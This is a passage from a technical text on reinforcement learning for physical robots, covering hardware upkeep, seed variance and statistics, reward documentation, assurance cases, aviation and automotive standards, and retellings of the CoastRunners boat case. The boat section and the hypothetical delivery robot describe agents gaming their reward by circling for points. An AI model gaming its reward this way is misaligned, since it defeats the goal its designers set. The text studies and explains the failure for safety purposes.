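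Ibarz and colleagues draw lessons mostly about upkeep. Running the robots around the clock exposed them to different lighting, but it also filled part of the data with nearly black images, because the ceiling lights switched themselves off at night. The team noticed only when they looked at samples. Worn fingers reduced one policy's performance by 5 percent after as few as 800 grasps on a single robot. A team that tests an old policy on Monday and a new one on Friday can therefore mistake wear for a worse policy, so Ibarz and colleagues recommend comparing the two side by side.

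Their walking robots were harder to keep going. Some learned gaits stopped working within weeks because the hardware had changed. In one project, a person had to carry the robot back to the start each time it reached the end of a 5 m track, and the experiment ended partly because the researchers' backs hurt. A simulator would not have revealed this limit on learning with physical machines. Frey and colleagues report that training for most low-level walking policies has since moved to simulation.

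### A walking robot with a new arm

Some teams still train on the machine itself. *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (Raffin, 2025) describes work at the German Aerospace Center with bert, a 3 kg four-legged robot. For an experiment with the International Space Station, the team fitted it with a 1 kg arm. Because the extra weight changes how the robot walks, the team retrained it with the arm in place. For a second mission, the team changed the arm's position and added a magnet.

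Raffin says one of the main difficulties is that exploration wears down the robot. Someone also had to reset it by hand, and training could take days.

He gave the learner less to learn. Each joint follows a simple wave, with one speed while the leg swings forward and another while it is on the ground, and the policy adds corrections. On a four-legged robot with springy joints, a policy trained from scratch walked at 0.14 m/s. Hand-tuned waves reached 0.16 m/s alone and 0.19 with learned corrections. When a program tuned the waves, they reached 0.26 m/s alone and 0.34 with corrections. These are single figures from one project, but they suggest that most of the improvement came from the waves, the conventional part of the controller. Ibarz and colleagues had reached the same view with their own walking robots. A built-in leg rhythm needed less tuning than a reward for smooth movement, and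 it made the policies safe enough to run on the robot.

Raffin ends with the idea of training in simulation first and then fine-tuning on the hardware. Companies have also begun to improve working robots by having them practise on the job. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* applies trial-and-error learning to production humanoids that first learned from human demonstrations. The company says performance rises predictably with robot time and that the trend points "all the way to 100% reliability". However, a trend fitted to common errors is poor evidence about rare ones.

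### Where the practical advice conflicts

Raffin, Miller, and Ibarz and colleagues all advise starting with something simple, or relying on prior knowledge, before attempting the full task. Morgenstein and Miller both record how widely the policy's actions still vary during training. Morgenstein considers this the most important number, because a spread that doesn't shrink means the policy hasn't learned what its actions do.

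Raffin recommends hard constraints for robots that learn on real hardware. Morgenstein, who is discussing training in a simulator, where a fall does no damage, says that hard constraints will hurt and that everything should be a soft penalty. Using soft penalties in the simulator and a hard filter on the machine would satisfy both. This combination has some support from Hamilton and colleagues, whose best policies were trained with penalties and no filter.

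A harder disagreement is over what the policy should observe. Miller thinks that most robot tasks need a history of past observations. Morgenstein thinks a history is a poor substitute for a program that estimates the robot's speed properly, and says that histories make policies overcautious. He allows exceptions for tasks that require memory and for robots with bad sensors. The delivery robot can measure its own speed from its wheels, so it doesn't need a history for that, but it might well need one to tell whether a pedestrian is about to turn.

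Morgenstein and Miller both distrust penalties for failure. Morgenstein warns that a walking robot that receives mostly penalties learns to fall over at once to end the run. He adds a small bonus for every step the robot stays up, while Miller ends the run when something goes wrong. The bonus works for walking, where the goal is to last longer, but it would be a mistake for a delivery. At 0.1 points per step, a robot that dawdles for 200 steps earns 20 points, twice the reward for reaching the door.

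Morgenstein also trains for two to five times longer than seems necessary. The main reward levels off early, but the small penalties for jerky movement and wasted energy, which make a gait gentle enough for real motors, take much longer to have an effect.

### Between one release and the next

This work continues after the robot goes into service. Gazi and colleagues describe a three-part cycle in which the system learns during a deployment, people analyse the data between deployments, and the team then releases a revised version. Their survey covers systems that interact with people, and its main example is HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks. The first deployment was for inactive adults in the American Midwest, the next two were for people with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth was for people with obesity in the Southwest. The team has since been preparing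 a fifth.

In a clinical trial, the team must usually fix the whole learning method in advance, because changing it midway can invalidate the results. The algorithm may adapt to each person during the trial, but the team can redesign it only afterwards. A delivery company could sensibly be stricter and freeze the policy itself while its robots are on the pavement.

Between deployments, the team can estimate from old logs how a new policy would have done. Suppose the old policy took the courtyard on 25 percent of trips and the road on the rest, averaging 9 points by the courtyard and 6 by the road. The new policy would take each route half the time. The team weights each logged trip by the new probability of its route divided by the old one, so a courtyard trip counts 0.5/0.25 = 2 times and a road trip 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67 times. The estimate for the new policy is 0.25 × 2 × 9 + 0.75 × 0.67 × 6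 ≈ 7.5 points per trip, compared with 6.75 for the old one.

The method fails if the old policy never used the courtyard, because no weight can make up for missing trips. Gazi and colleagues discuss the resulting conflict at length. A robot that always takes the best route found so far serves today's customers well but gives the company little new data for the next release. The estimate also depends on an accurate log. If the filter turned the robot back from the courtyard but the log shows only the intended route, the analyst will count a trip along the road as one through the courtyard.

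Gazi and colleagues also describe simulators that a team updates with data from each deployment and uses to choose the next version. For the delivery robot, braking records from a wet autumn could replace the guessed range of 1.5 to 2.5 m/s². If the records show that the robot sometimes brakes at only 1 m/s², the team has to retrain the policy and raise the filter's threshold well above 1.5 m.

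## When is a result solid enough to pass on?

If the delivery company tells another firm how it trained its robot, the second firm could follow the same method and get a robot that hardly delivers anything, even if neither firm made a mistake. Training depends partly on luck, because the neural network starts from random numbers and the learner explores by trying random actions. A seed is the number that fixes this randomness for one run, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different policies.

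Suppose the first company trained five policies, each with a different seed, and they delivered 90, 88, 91, 30 and 89 percent of parcels on time. The mean of 77.6 suggests a mediocre policy, but four were good and one was nearly useless. The median is 89, and it would still be 89 if the two lowest runs had both scored zero. The mean of the best three is 90, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell that a run failed.

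A confidence interval adds a range to the mean. The usual formula is

mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, n is the number of runs, and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. For these five runs, the 95 percent interval is 77.6 ± 33, or about 45 to 111. No robot can deliver 111 percent of its parcels. The formula assumes bell-shaped scores, and these aren't. With so few runs, the company would do best to publish all five scores.

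### A reliable recipe and a reliable policy

The company will put only one of the five policies on its robots, presumably the one that scored 91. A firm that wants to copy the training method needs to run it with many seeds to learn how often it succeeds. Pedestrians' safety depends on how often the chosen policy fails, and measuring that takes many trials of that policy. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to one rat and the algorithm with its settings to a breed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) measures how much the scores of a single trained Atari agent vary.

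If a policy fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. If a policy completes 300 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

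Ten robots making 20 trips a day each would finish 300 trips in a day and a half, but a 1 percent bound on the failure rate is far too loose for a large fleet. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000 trips, the company needs 30,000 trips without a failure. If it retrains the policy along the way, it has to restart the count.

The trials also have to be independent, and on real machines they often aren't. Mud on a camera in the morning can affect every trip that day. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, has this problem because each job starts from the state the last one left. It recommends counting whole runs or allowing for the links between jobs. If 300 clean jobs came from 10 runs of 30 jobs each, the evidence is 10 clean runs, which only puts an upper bound of about 26 percent on the share of runs with a failure.

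A robot hand's 300 successful grasps of six new objects are weak evidence that it can grasp a seventh. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, counts objects rather than grasps when it assesses claims about unfamiliar objects.

### Ten identical runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested four popular algorithms on simulated bodies that run, hop and swim, mostly with five random seeds per setting. In one experiment, they trained a simulated runner ten times with the same algorithm, TRPO, changing only the seed. They divided the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference between them had a p-value of 0.0016.

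That p-value is suspiciously small. A sound test on randomly divided, identical runs would produce one that small only about once in 600 attempts, so either the split was very unlucky or the test exaggerated the difference. Even so, a paper could have presented one group as an improvement on the other if the two had been given different names.

Settings that a paper might leave out also affected results. On the same runner, enlarging the policy network of another algorithm, PPO, lowered its average return from 2,201 to −1,180. Three published programs for TRPO, run with the same settings, had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. A firm could therefore copy the right algorithm and still get a poor result because it downloaded a different program.

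Henderson and colleagues also listed how many runs seven earlier papers used. Four averaged three or five runs, one averaged between three and nine, and two reported only their best two to five runs. Selecting the best runs raises the delivery company's figure from 77.6 to 90.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) took up the obvious next question. A standard approximation for comparing two methods is

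n ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

where n is the number of runs per method, σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference between the methods. This gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If runs vary by 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes about 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 100.

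Some measurements need only one run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, defends a single-seed result about a technique for generating text faster because the result varied by only about 1.6 percentage points across the settings tried. The guide doesn't make this exception for claims that one training method beats another or that training is stable.

### A hundred runs of 26 games

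In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, a benchmark on which most papers had used three or five runs. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

The median score across games varied so much that estimating it reliably took 50 to 100 runs, well above the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly thought sufficient. At least one published ranking of two algorithms was probably reversed. Another comparison depended on the scoring rule, because one team had reported the maximum of several evaluations instead of the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm the same way, it scored far higher than the supposedly better one.

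They knew that few teams could do 100 runs, so they proposed ways to get more information from a few. One is the stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program draws runs at random from those available, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the team ran. It calculates the overall score, repeats the whole process thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95 percent of the scores. The method worked well with 10 runs per game, but its ranges were too narrow with three.

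Their other main proposal is the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement, and one unusually high score can't dominate it.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice for judging one machine on one task, however, because it can hide the failures an engineer most needs to know about. Dropping the best and worst of the delivery company's five runs gives an average of 89, which again hides the failed run. Patterson and colleagues make this objection using DQN, a well-known algorithm that occasionally failed badly in almost every environment they tried. A few DQN agents learned to jump off a simulated cliff immediately, every time.

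### Rare failures and favoured methods

In another example, about 5 percent of DQN's training runs went badly. The chance that ten runs include no bad ones is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so most teams that stopped at ten would have thought the algorithm reliable. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately.

Adding runs narrows the confidence interval for the mean but doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval for a reader who will train only one policy, because it estimates the range that contains, say, 90 percent of all runs.

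They also repeated a famous comparison in which a new algorithm, SAC, had beaten an older one, DDPG, on the simulated runner, using 30 seeds instead of the original five. When they followed the paper's description, their average for SAC was lower than the paper had reported. They then found that examples in the published code began with 10,000 random actions, a step the paper didn't mention. With this step added, their average roughly matched the original, although their runs still varied more. Keeping only the best five of their 30 seeds made the match closer still. That doesn't show that the original team selected seeds, since five ordinary runs can also give similar results by chance.

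When Patterson and colleagues gave DDPG well-tuned settings, it was competitive with SAC and probably better when neither algorithm had the random start. Researchers spend months tuning their own method and much less time on its rivals, a general problem that Patterson and colleagues call the designer's curse.

Tuning can appear to improve a method even when it has no effect. Suppose a team tries 100 settings, with one run each, and the settings make no difference. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the best of the 100 will be about 12 points above the true average. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning every method in a comparison on one group of seeds and reporting its results on another.

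Even careful statistics can't show that a result will carry over to a different task or algorithm. Some reward functions suit only the algorithm they were tuned with, and most of the design choices BIRD tested gave no clear benefit across several systems.

### What papers do now

Nobody appears to have audited a large sample of papers from 2025 and 2026, so the evidence on current practice comes from individual examples, which vary a lot. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds for each version of its method. When all 50 runs reach a certain stage of the task, it reports a 95 percent interval of 92.9 to 100 percent for the chance that a new run will reach it too. *CIG* (2026) uses five seeds with the interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals, which it calls the "community accepted way". *RL-IF* (2026) does not really answer a checklist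 question about error bars; it states that every experiment used at least three seeds.

Reporting an interval isn't enough if its formula doesn't suit the number of runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) rightly prefers intervals to bare averages, but its formula uses a multiplier of 1.96, which suits large samples. For three runs the multiplier should be 4.3, so the paper's formula would give an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

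*CRAX* (2026), a set of fast simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning, measured how much extra seeds narrow the 95 percent interval around the mean. The interval typically extended about 90 percent of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. On two of the eight tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

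A published seed lets another team check that one run happened as described, but it doesn't show whether that run was typical. *GzDRL* (2026) makes a popular robot simulator repeatable. In its tests, five runs with the same seed gave identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely.

Researchers sometimes catch their own errors by repeating a training run. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) is about software agents that operate a computer screen. An earlier draft claimed that one training method never taught the agent a particular click, because a single trained model had produced it in none of 14 tests. When the researchers trained five models, they produced the click in 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 percent of tests. The researchers withdrew the claim, and the paper explains why.

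### Repeating a result on another robot

Physical experiments add variation that random seeds don't control. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) says that papers often give a success rate with little or no information on how many attempts were made, how each began, or what counted as success. The paper covers learned robot policies in general, including those trained without reinforcement learning.

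Even after 100 independent attempts, an estimated success rate has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* finds that few groups make that many attempts. It singles out a team at the Toyota Research Institute, which made 50 attempts on real robots for each combination of task, policy and condition, in random order and without the evaluators knowing which policy was running. That team warned of a significant risk that many robotics papers measure "statistical noise". The RoboArena project ran thousands of trials across seven institutions but published no confidence intervals.

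*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one laboratory reports 82 percent success at folding cloth and another gets 61 percent on a different arm. The method might be fragile, the camera's position might be off by 8 millimetres, or the second arm might receive commands 20 times a second instead of 50. Nobody can interpret the gap without knowing details like the camera position and command rate.

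The paper proposes calling a replication successful when the confidence intervals of the two success rates overlap. This rule makes replication easier to claim with less testing. With 50 attempts each, the intervals are about 69 to 90 percent and 47 to 73 percent, so the replication counts as successful. With the same success rates but 100 attempts each, they are about 73 to 88 percent and 51 to 70 percent, so it fails. An interval for the difference between the two rates would be more informative, because it shows how large a drop is consistent with the data.

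Published cases of one laboratory repeating another's reinforcement learning result on hardware seem rare. Shared, inexpensive robots could make such repetition easier. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes an open design for a small walking robot, with experiments meant to give positive results within an hour. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot for under $1,000 that works a game controller while a camera films the screen. They ran it for weeks without a mechanical failure. Even on this robot, small differences in conditions between training and later use made policies noticeably worse.

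### When more runs are too expensive

Thirty day-long training runs would occupy a robot for a month and wear it down. The objection to so many runs is stronger for an expensive humanoid or for any task where failure breaks something.

Patterson and colleagues argue that researchers who can't run enough trials should do different research, as a laboratory that can afford only one rat would have to. That seems right for a claim that one algorithm beats another, but too strict for engineering. They also distinguish scientific studies from demonstrations, and a single robot that learns to climb stairs demonstrates that the method can work.

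Teams can also learn more from each trial. Testing two policies on the same route, in the same hour and with the same parcel removes much of the variation between trials, so a real difference shows up in fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) replaces success or failure with a more detailed measure, such as how far the robot got, and uses a sequential test, which lets a team stop once the evidence is strong enough. A team that checks an ordinary test after every trial and stops as soon as it shows an improvement will find too many false improvements, so a sequential test sets a stricter standard to allow for the repeated checks.

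For robots that learn in simulation, as most walking robots now do, a team can train 30 policies in the simulator and use its hardware time to test the one it plans to deploy. The simulated runs show how reliably the training method works, at least in the simulator, and the physical trials test the policy that people will encounter.

Warnings need much less evidence than recommendations. If the delivery robot circles a checkpoint even once, the reward function allows circling. Another company with a similar reward function would want to know that, even if nobody knows how often it happens.

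## What should a team write down, and do safety standards ask for it?

Another firm can check whether its own robot could also circle for points only if it knows the delivery company's reward function, discount factor, rules for ending a run and time step, and how the company arrived at the reward. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave the first four of these in full.

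For the delivery robot, a complete specification fits in a short table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 points for leaving the parcel at the right door, −10 million for a collision, 0 otherwise |
| Training reward | The task reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the number of checkpoints behind the robot on its route. The collision penalty starts at −10 and reaches its full value before training ends |
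| Limit | On average, at most 1 close pass an hour |
| Discount factor | 1 for scoring, 0.999 for learning |
| End of a run | Delivery, collision, flat battery or 600 steps. Φ is 0 at the end of every run |
| Time step | 1 second |
| History | Version 1 paid 1 point per checkpoint and the robot circled. The team then switched to the shaping above and tuned it with one algorithm, PPO |

The same discount factor sets a robot a different problem if the time step changes, so a team should write down both. The time step is easy to forget because it looks like a software detail. Suppose a second firm copies the discount factor of 0.999 but runs its policy ten times a second instead of once. For a door five minutes away, the 10 points are worth 7.4 at the outset with one-second steps, since 0.999^300 ≈ 0.74, but only 0.5 with steps of a tenth of a second.

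The rules for ending a run matter in a similar way. Early in training, the robot loses only 10 points for a collision. If the run continued afterwards, a robot could hit someone and then deliver the parcel, and the delivery reward would cancel the penalty. Other firms can use the last row of the table to avoid the first mistake and to see that the shaping may not suit a different algorithm.

### Reward Reports

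The table describes the robot as its designers planned it. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a longer document that a team keeps revising while the system is in use. It has six parts:

1. System details: who runs the system, the dates when the reward function is in force, and whom to contact.
2. Optimisation intent: the goal, the measures that make up the reward, the measures that people watch but have left out of the reward, and known cases of reward hacking.
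3. Institutional interface: whose work the system takes over, whom it affects, and how they can contest what it does.
4. Implementation: how the designers built and weighted the reward, how they measure each component, which algorithm they use, and how new data gets back into training.
5. Evaluation: what tests the team ran before release, how far the results apply to real use, and what standards the system has to meet.
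6. Maintenance: when the team will next review the report, which events should prompt an earlier review, and a log of changes with the reasons for them.

For the delivery robot, the second part would include the number of times supervisors press the stop button. The third would cover how a wheelchair user can complain about a robot that keeps blocking a ramp.

Gilbert and colleagues want the report revised after release because some important properties of a system appear only in use. They distinguish three kinds of feedback. Control feedback links what the system observes to what it does, as when the robot slows down for a pedestrian. Behaviour feedback changes the policy itself, as when the company retrains the robot on last month's trips. Exogenous feedback changes the world around the system. If the robots always give way, students may learn to step in front of them, and a policy that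 worked well in May would then lead to late deliveries by October.

This last kind of feedback can cause trouble even if nobody changes the software. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, California, where navigation apps sent so many drivers down the same short cut that suburban roads jammed.

The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Its 175-billion-parameter language model supplied the control feedback. People could mark replies as inappropriate, and these marks were behaviour feedback because Meta planned to use them in later updates. Meta also intended to release data on the chatbot's performance so that other researchers could build safer systems, which Gilbert and colleagues count as a constructive form of exogenous feedback.

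Meta had already published model cards (short descriptions of a trained model) for its chatbot. Gilbert and colleagues worked with the chatbot's designers to turn these into a Reward Report, which raised questions that even an accurate model card can leave open: how often Meta would retrain the model, what the chatbot would have to say before Meta took it offline, and who could veto its public use. A model card also doesn't record why the designers chose a learning method or what evidence would change their minds.

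The group had proposed the same idea earlier that year in a policy white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022). The later paper adds sample reports on a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, and invites others to contribute to a public collection. The samples show that people can fill in the template for very different systems, but Gilbert and colleagues did not test whether a team with a Reward Report catches more faults.

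The template also has gaps. Its questions cover the planning horizon and how the designers engineered the reward, but none explicitly mentions the discount factor, the time step or the rules for ending a run. A team could answer every question without giving another firm enough information to calculate the return.

### A claim, an argument and evidence

A specification tells a reader what the team built, and an assurance case, also called a safety case, argues that the result is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that conclusion into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. One claim for the delivery robot might be:

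"On a dry path, the robot stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle."

The argument is the safety filter's braking calculation, in which the robot stops at least 10 cm short. The evidence is braking tests on dry paving, timing records for the brakes, and tests showing that the distance sensor never overestimates by 10 cm or more.

Writing this down makes the argument easier to challenge. A reviewer can ask about glass doors, which the sensor may not detect. If a buyer later finds a cheaper sensor with an error of 15 cm, the case shows which claim no longer holds and which tests to repeat. Without a written record, the only person who knew the 10 cm figure might be an engineer who has since left.

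The evidence also has to describe the system that is running. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study on a platform for building assurance cases, describes an agent that learns in simulation and then works with live traffic data. The agent's developers fix the policy before the trial, so earlier tests still apply. If the policy kept learning, each update could invalidate some of those tests.

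### A vehicle that passed its first tests

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), turns this approach into a step-by-step method for machine learning, with reusable patterns for the arguments. The guidance is voluntary and suits supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, by Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), adapts the method to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

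Both versions have six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. The third stage changes most, because a reinforcement learner generates its own data as it acts. Three plans replace the dataset: one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, so that they can't tune the policy to pass.

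In reinforcement learning, the AMLAS criteria for a dataset apply largely to the simulator. Its physics must be accurate, and it must cover the conditions in which the machine will work. The simulated sensor readings must resemble real ones, and important situations must come up often enough in training. The team should record the reward function in a development log. The log of failures after deployment must include sequences of states, because the action that caused a crash may have come many steps earlier.

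Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated vehicle that delivers goods. The vehicle must reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage the goods, and hit an obstacle in at most 10 percent of missions.

| Measure | Required | Developers' test | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
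|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The developers' results met all three targets, so the vehicle went to the verification team. That team repeated the random trials and got similar figures. It also ran another 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour, then used a model checker to calculate from that model that the vehicle would complete 60.4 percent of missions. Then the team started 250 missions within 0.3 m of the obstacle, and the vehicle missed two of its three targets. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage to revise the plans.

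This supports using independent testers, since the developers' random trials had missed the weakness. But the evidence for the original pass was weaker than it looks, because with 1,000 trials, a completion rate of 60.2 percent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the true rate could easily be below 60 percent. The drop to 57.6 percent could also be due to chance. The increase of about half in time spent in unsafe zones is more convincing evidence of the weakness.

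The figures for unsafe zones don't match the requirement either, because the limit of 20 steps applies to each mission and the test results are averages across missions. If three-quarters of missions spent 5 steps in the zones and the rest spent 47, the average would be 15.5 even though a quarter of the missions were far over the limit. An assurance case puts the claim and the evidence side by side, so a reviewer who compares them can easily spot this kind of mismatch.

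The paper also contains errors that matter to anyone reusing the work. Its formula subtracts a penalty from the reward, but the penalty for a collision is −10, so the formula as printed adds 10 points to the vehicle's reward for hitting the obstacle. The model-checking rules swap the codes for reaching the goal and for colliding, so one rule, taken literally, requires a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. The reported results suggest that these errors are only in the write-up. The paper refers readers to its code for details of the networks, but doesn't itself give the discount factor or the length of a time step.

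### What the standards cover

AMLAS-RL is a research proposal with one simulated example. The documents that industry and regulators use say much less about reinforcement learning.

The car safety standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, an idea older than the recent guidance on AI. Reward hacking fits this description well because the learning algorithm has not malfunctioned. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists an annex to ISO 21448 on the implications of machine learning. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case from developers and doesn't prescribe the technology.

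The newest of the car documents is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in December 2024 as a specification, a step below a full standard, and had marked it for revision by February 2026. The document explains how to support a claim that an AI system in a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It covers machine learning in general and leaves out the details of particular methods, so a team is unlikely to find instructions there for checking a reward function. It applies to series-production road vehicles, so it doesn't cover a pavement robot.

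Aviation has gone further, at least on paper. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024. The guidance defines reinforcement learning in a short paragraph and leaves the rest to a later update. It covers systems that assist people or work under their full oversight, and postpones systems with full authority to act. Both postponements apply to a controller trained by reinforcement learning that flies an aircraft by itself.

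Even for supervised learning, EASA said it would not initially accept applications at the most safety-critical levels, because it had too little experience with the methods. It described Issue 02 as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance.

A draft of Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment from June to 12 August, explicitly adds reinforcement learning. It also covers "advanced automation", where the person in charge may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference.

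EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The plan for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases it on Issue 02, the version that left reinforcement learning for later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March, that EASA's replies were still pending in September, and that a second proposal will set requirements for each area of aviation.

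A team training an autonomous system can find plenty of mostly useful official advice on requirements, testing and safety arguments, but has to rely on research papers for the reward function. AMLAS-RL comes closest to covering the five items at the start of this section. It calls for the reward function in the log and the rules for ending a run in the training plan, but doesn't mention the discount factor or the time step by name.

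### Cost, secrecy and unread documents

EASA's general principle that effort should match the risk and how far people rely on the system seems right for documentation too. A Reward Report has 26 headings, several with half a dozen questions, and the team has to revisit them for as long as the system runs. That would be far too much work for two students with a robot arm in a cage. The table for the delivery robot takes perhaps an hour, so any team that trains a policy can make one. An assurance case is worth the effort once the machine works near people, and a Reward Report is worth it once the team plans to retrain the system after release.

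When a team leaves details out, readers have to find them. Knox and colleagues, for example, had to question researchers about their papers.

A company has a real reason not to publish a good reward function, because it can take experts a long time to refine. But the company can show the full specification to an independent assessor under a confidentiality agreement. It can also share a warning without the formula. For example, reporting that a robot drove in circles when it was rewarded for each checkpoint could help a competitor avoid an accident while revealing very little else.

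The objection I would take most seriously, if I ran the delivery company, is that nobody reads the documents.

 

The AMLAS-RL paper is about careful assurance, but it was published with the swapped codes and the reversed sign, which suggests that filling in a form doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. A long document can even do harm if managers treat its existence as proof of safety.

Two practices make this less likely. The training program can read the reward function, discount factor, time step and ending rules from the same file that produces the written specification, so the two can't differ. Before each release, someone who didn't write the specification can use it to calculate by hand the return of a delivery, a parked robot and a collision. With the formula that Imrie and colleagues printed, that person would have found within minutes that a collision earns 10 points.

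## How do lessons about failure travel between research groups?

A record of a failure helps another team only if that team finds it, understands it and changes what it does. One of the failures researchers have retold most often is that of a boat in a video game, so it is a good test of how much of a lesson survives retelling.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a learner trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and OpenAI trained the learner on the game's score. The learner found a lagoon where it could turn the boat in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other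 boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the learner still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for comparing learning algorithms, so the score was both the reward and the measure of task performance. The benchmark had no separate metric that could reveal a lack of progress while the reward rose. The boat scored higher than a person, which counted as better racing on the benchmark. To notice the problem, somebody had to watch the boat or count the races it finished.

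Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies. The learner could copy people playing the game, people could rate its runs, or the learner could train on many racing games and infer that finishing usually matters. They warned that if most racing games barely punish driving off the road, the third remedy may teach the learner that leaving the road is harmless in a setting where it isn't. They did not test any of the remedies in the post.

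### What changed in the retelling

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues described the boat's points as a shaping reward that had changed the best policy. But in OpenAI's account, the points were not added to a separate reward for finishing, because there was none.

The way to fix a similar fault depends on whether the original reward included finishing the race. If the boat's designers had rewarded finishing and added points for targets, they could have turned those points into potential-based shaping, which gives no net reward for going round in a circle. With only the target points to convert, every way of driving would receive the same total, so the designers would first have to add a reward for crossing the finishing line.

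The boat also appears at the start of *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a theory paper from 2022, where it collects "powerups" instead of hitting targets. The paper defines the problem formally using two reward functions, one that the learner maximises and one that captures what people want. The pair is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return under the first while lowering it under the second.

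Suppose the delivery robot has three options. It can stay at the depot, which earns 0 points and has a value of 0 to the customer. It can leave the parcel at the campus gate, for 5 points and a value of 1, or take it to the right door, for 10 points and a value of 10. Among these three, a higher score always means better service.

If the robot chooses at random, going to the door on 40 percent of trips and staying at the depot on the rest, it averages 4 points and its service is worth 4. If it switches to leaving every parcel at the gate, its score rises to 5, but the value of its service falls to 1.

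The paper proves that this happens very generally. If the learner can choose from all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Useful unhackable pairs do exist if the learner can choose only from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

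Other retellings kept less detail. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and the party harmed. One classification correctly attributes the failure to specification. Another, assigned by a program, gives the timing as "post-deployment" and the risk as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. But the boat was part of a video-game experiment, and it maximised the score that OpenAI had chosen. An engineer who filters the database for failures in deployed systems would find this experiment among the results.

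In Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), a teaching exercise about the boat, students discuss how to detect and prevent such behaviour in real systems. The suggested reading includes OpenAI's post, but a student who reads only that won't learn about potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell published 17 years before the post.

All four retellings cite the original post, where readers can find what the retellings leave out. Someone who reads only a retelling will learn that a boat went in circles, but probably not how to prevent a similar failure.

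### Krakovna's list

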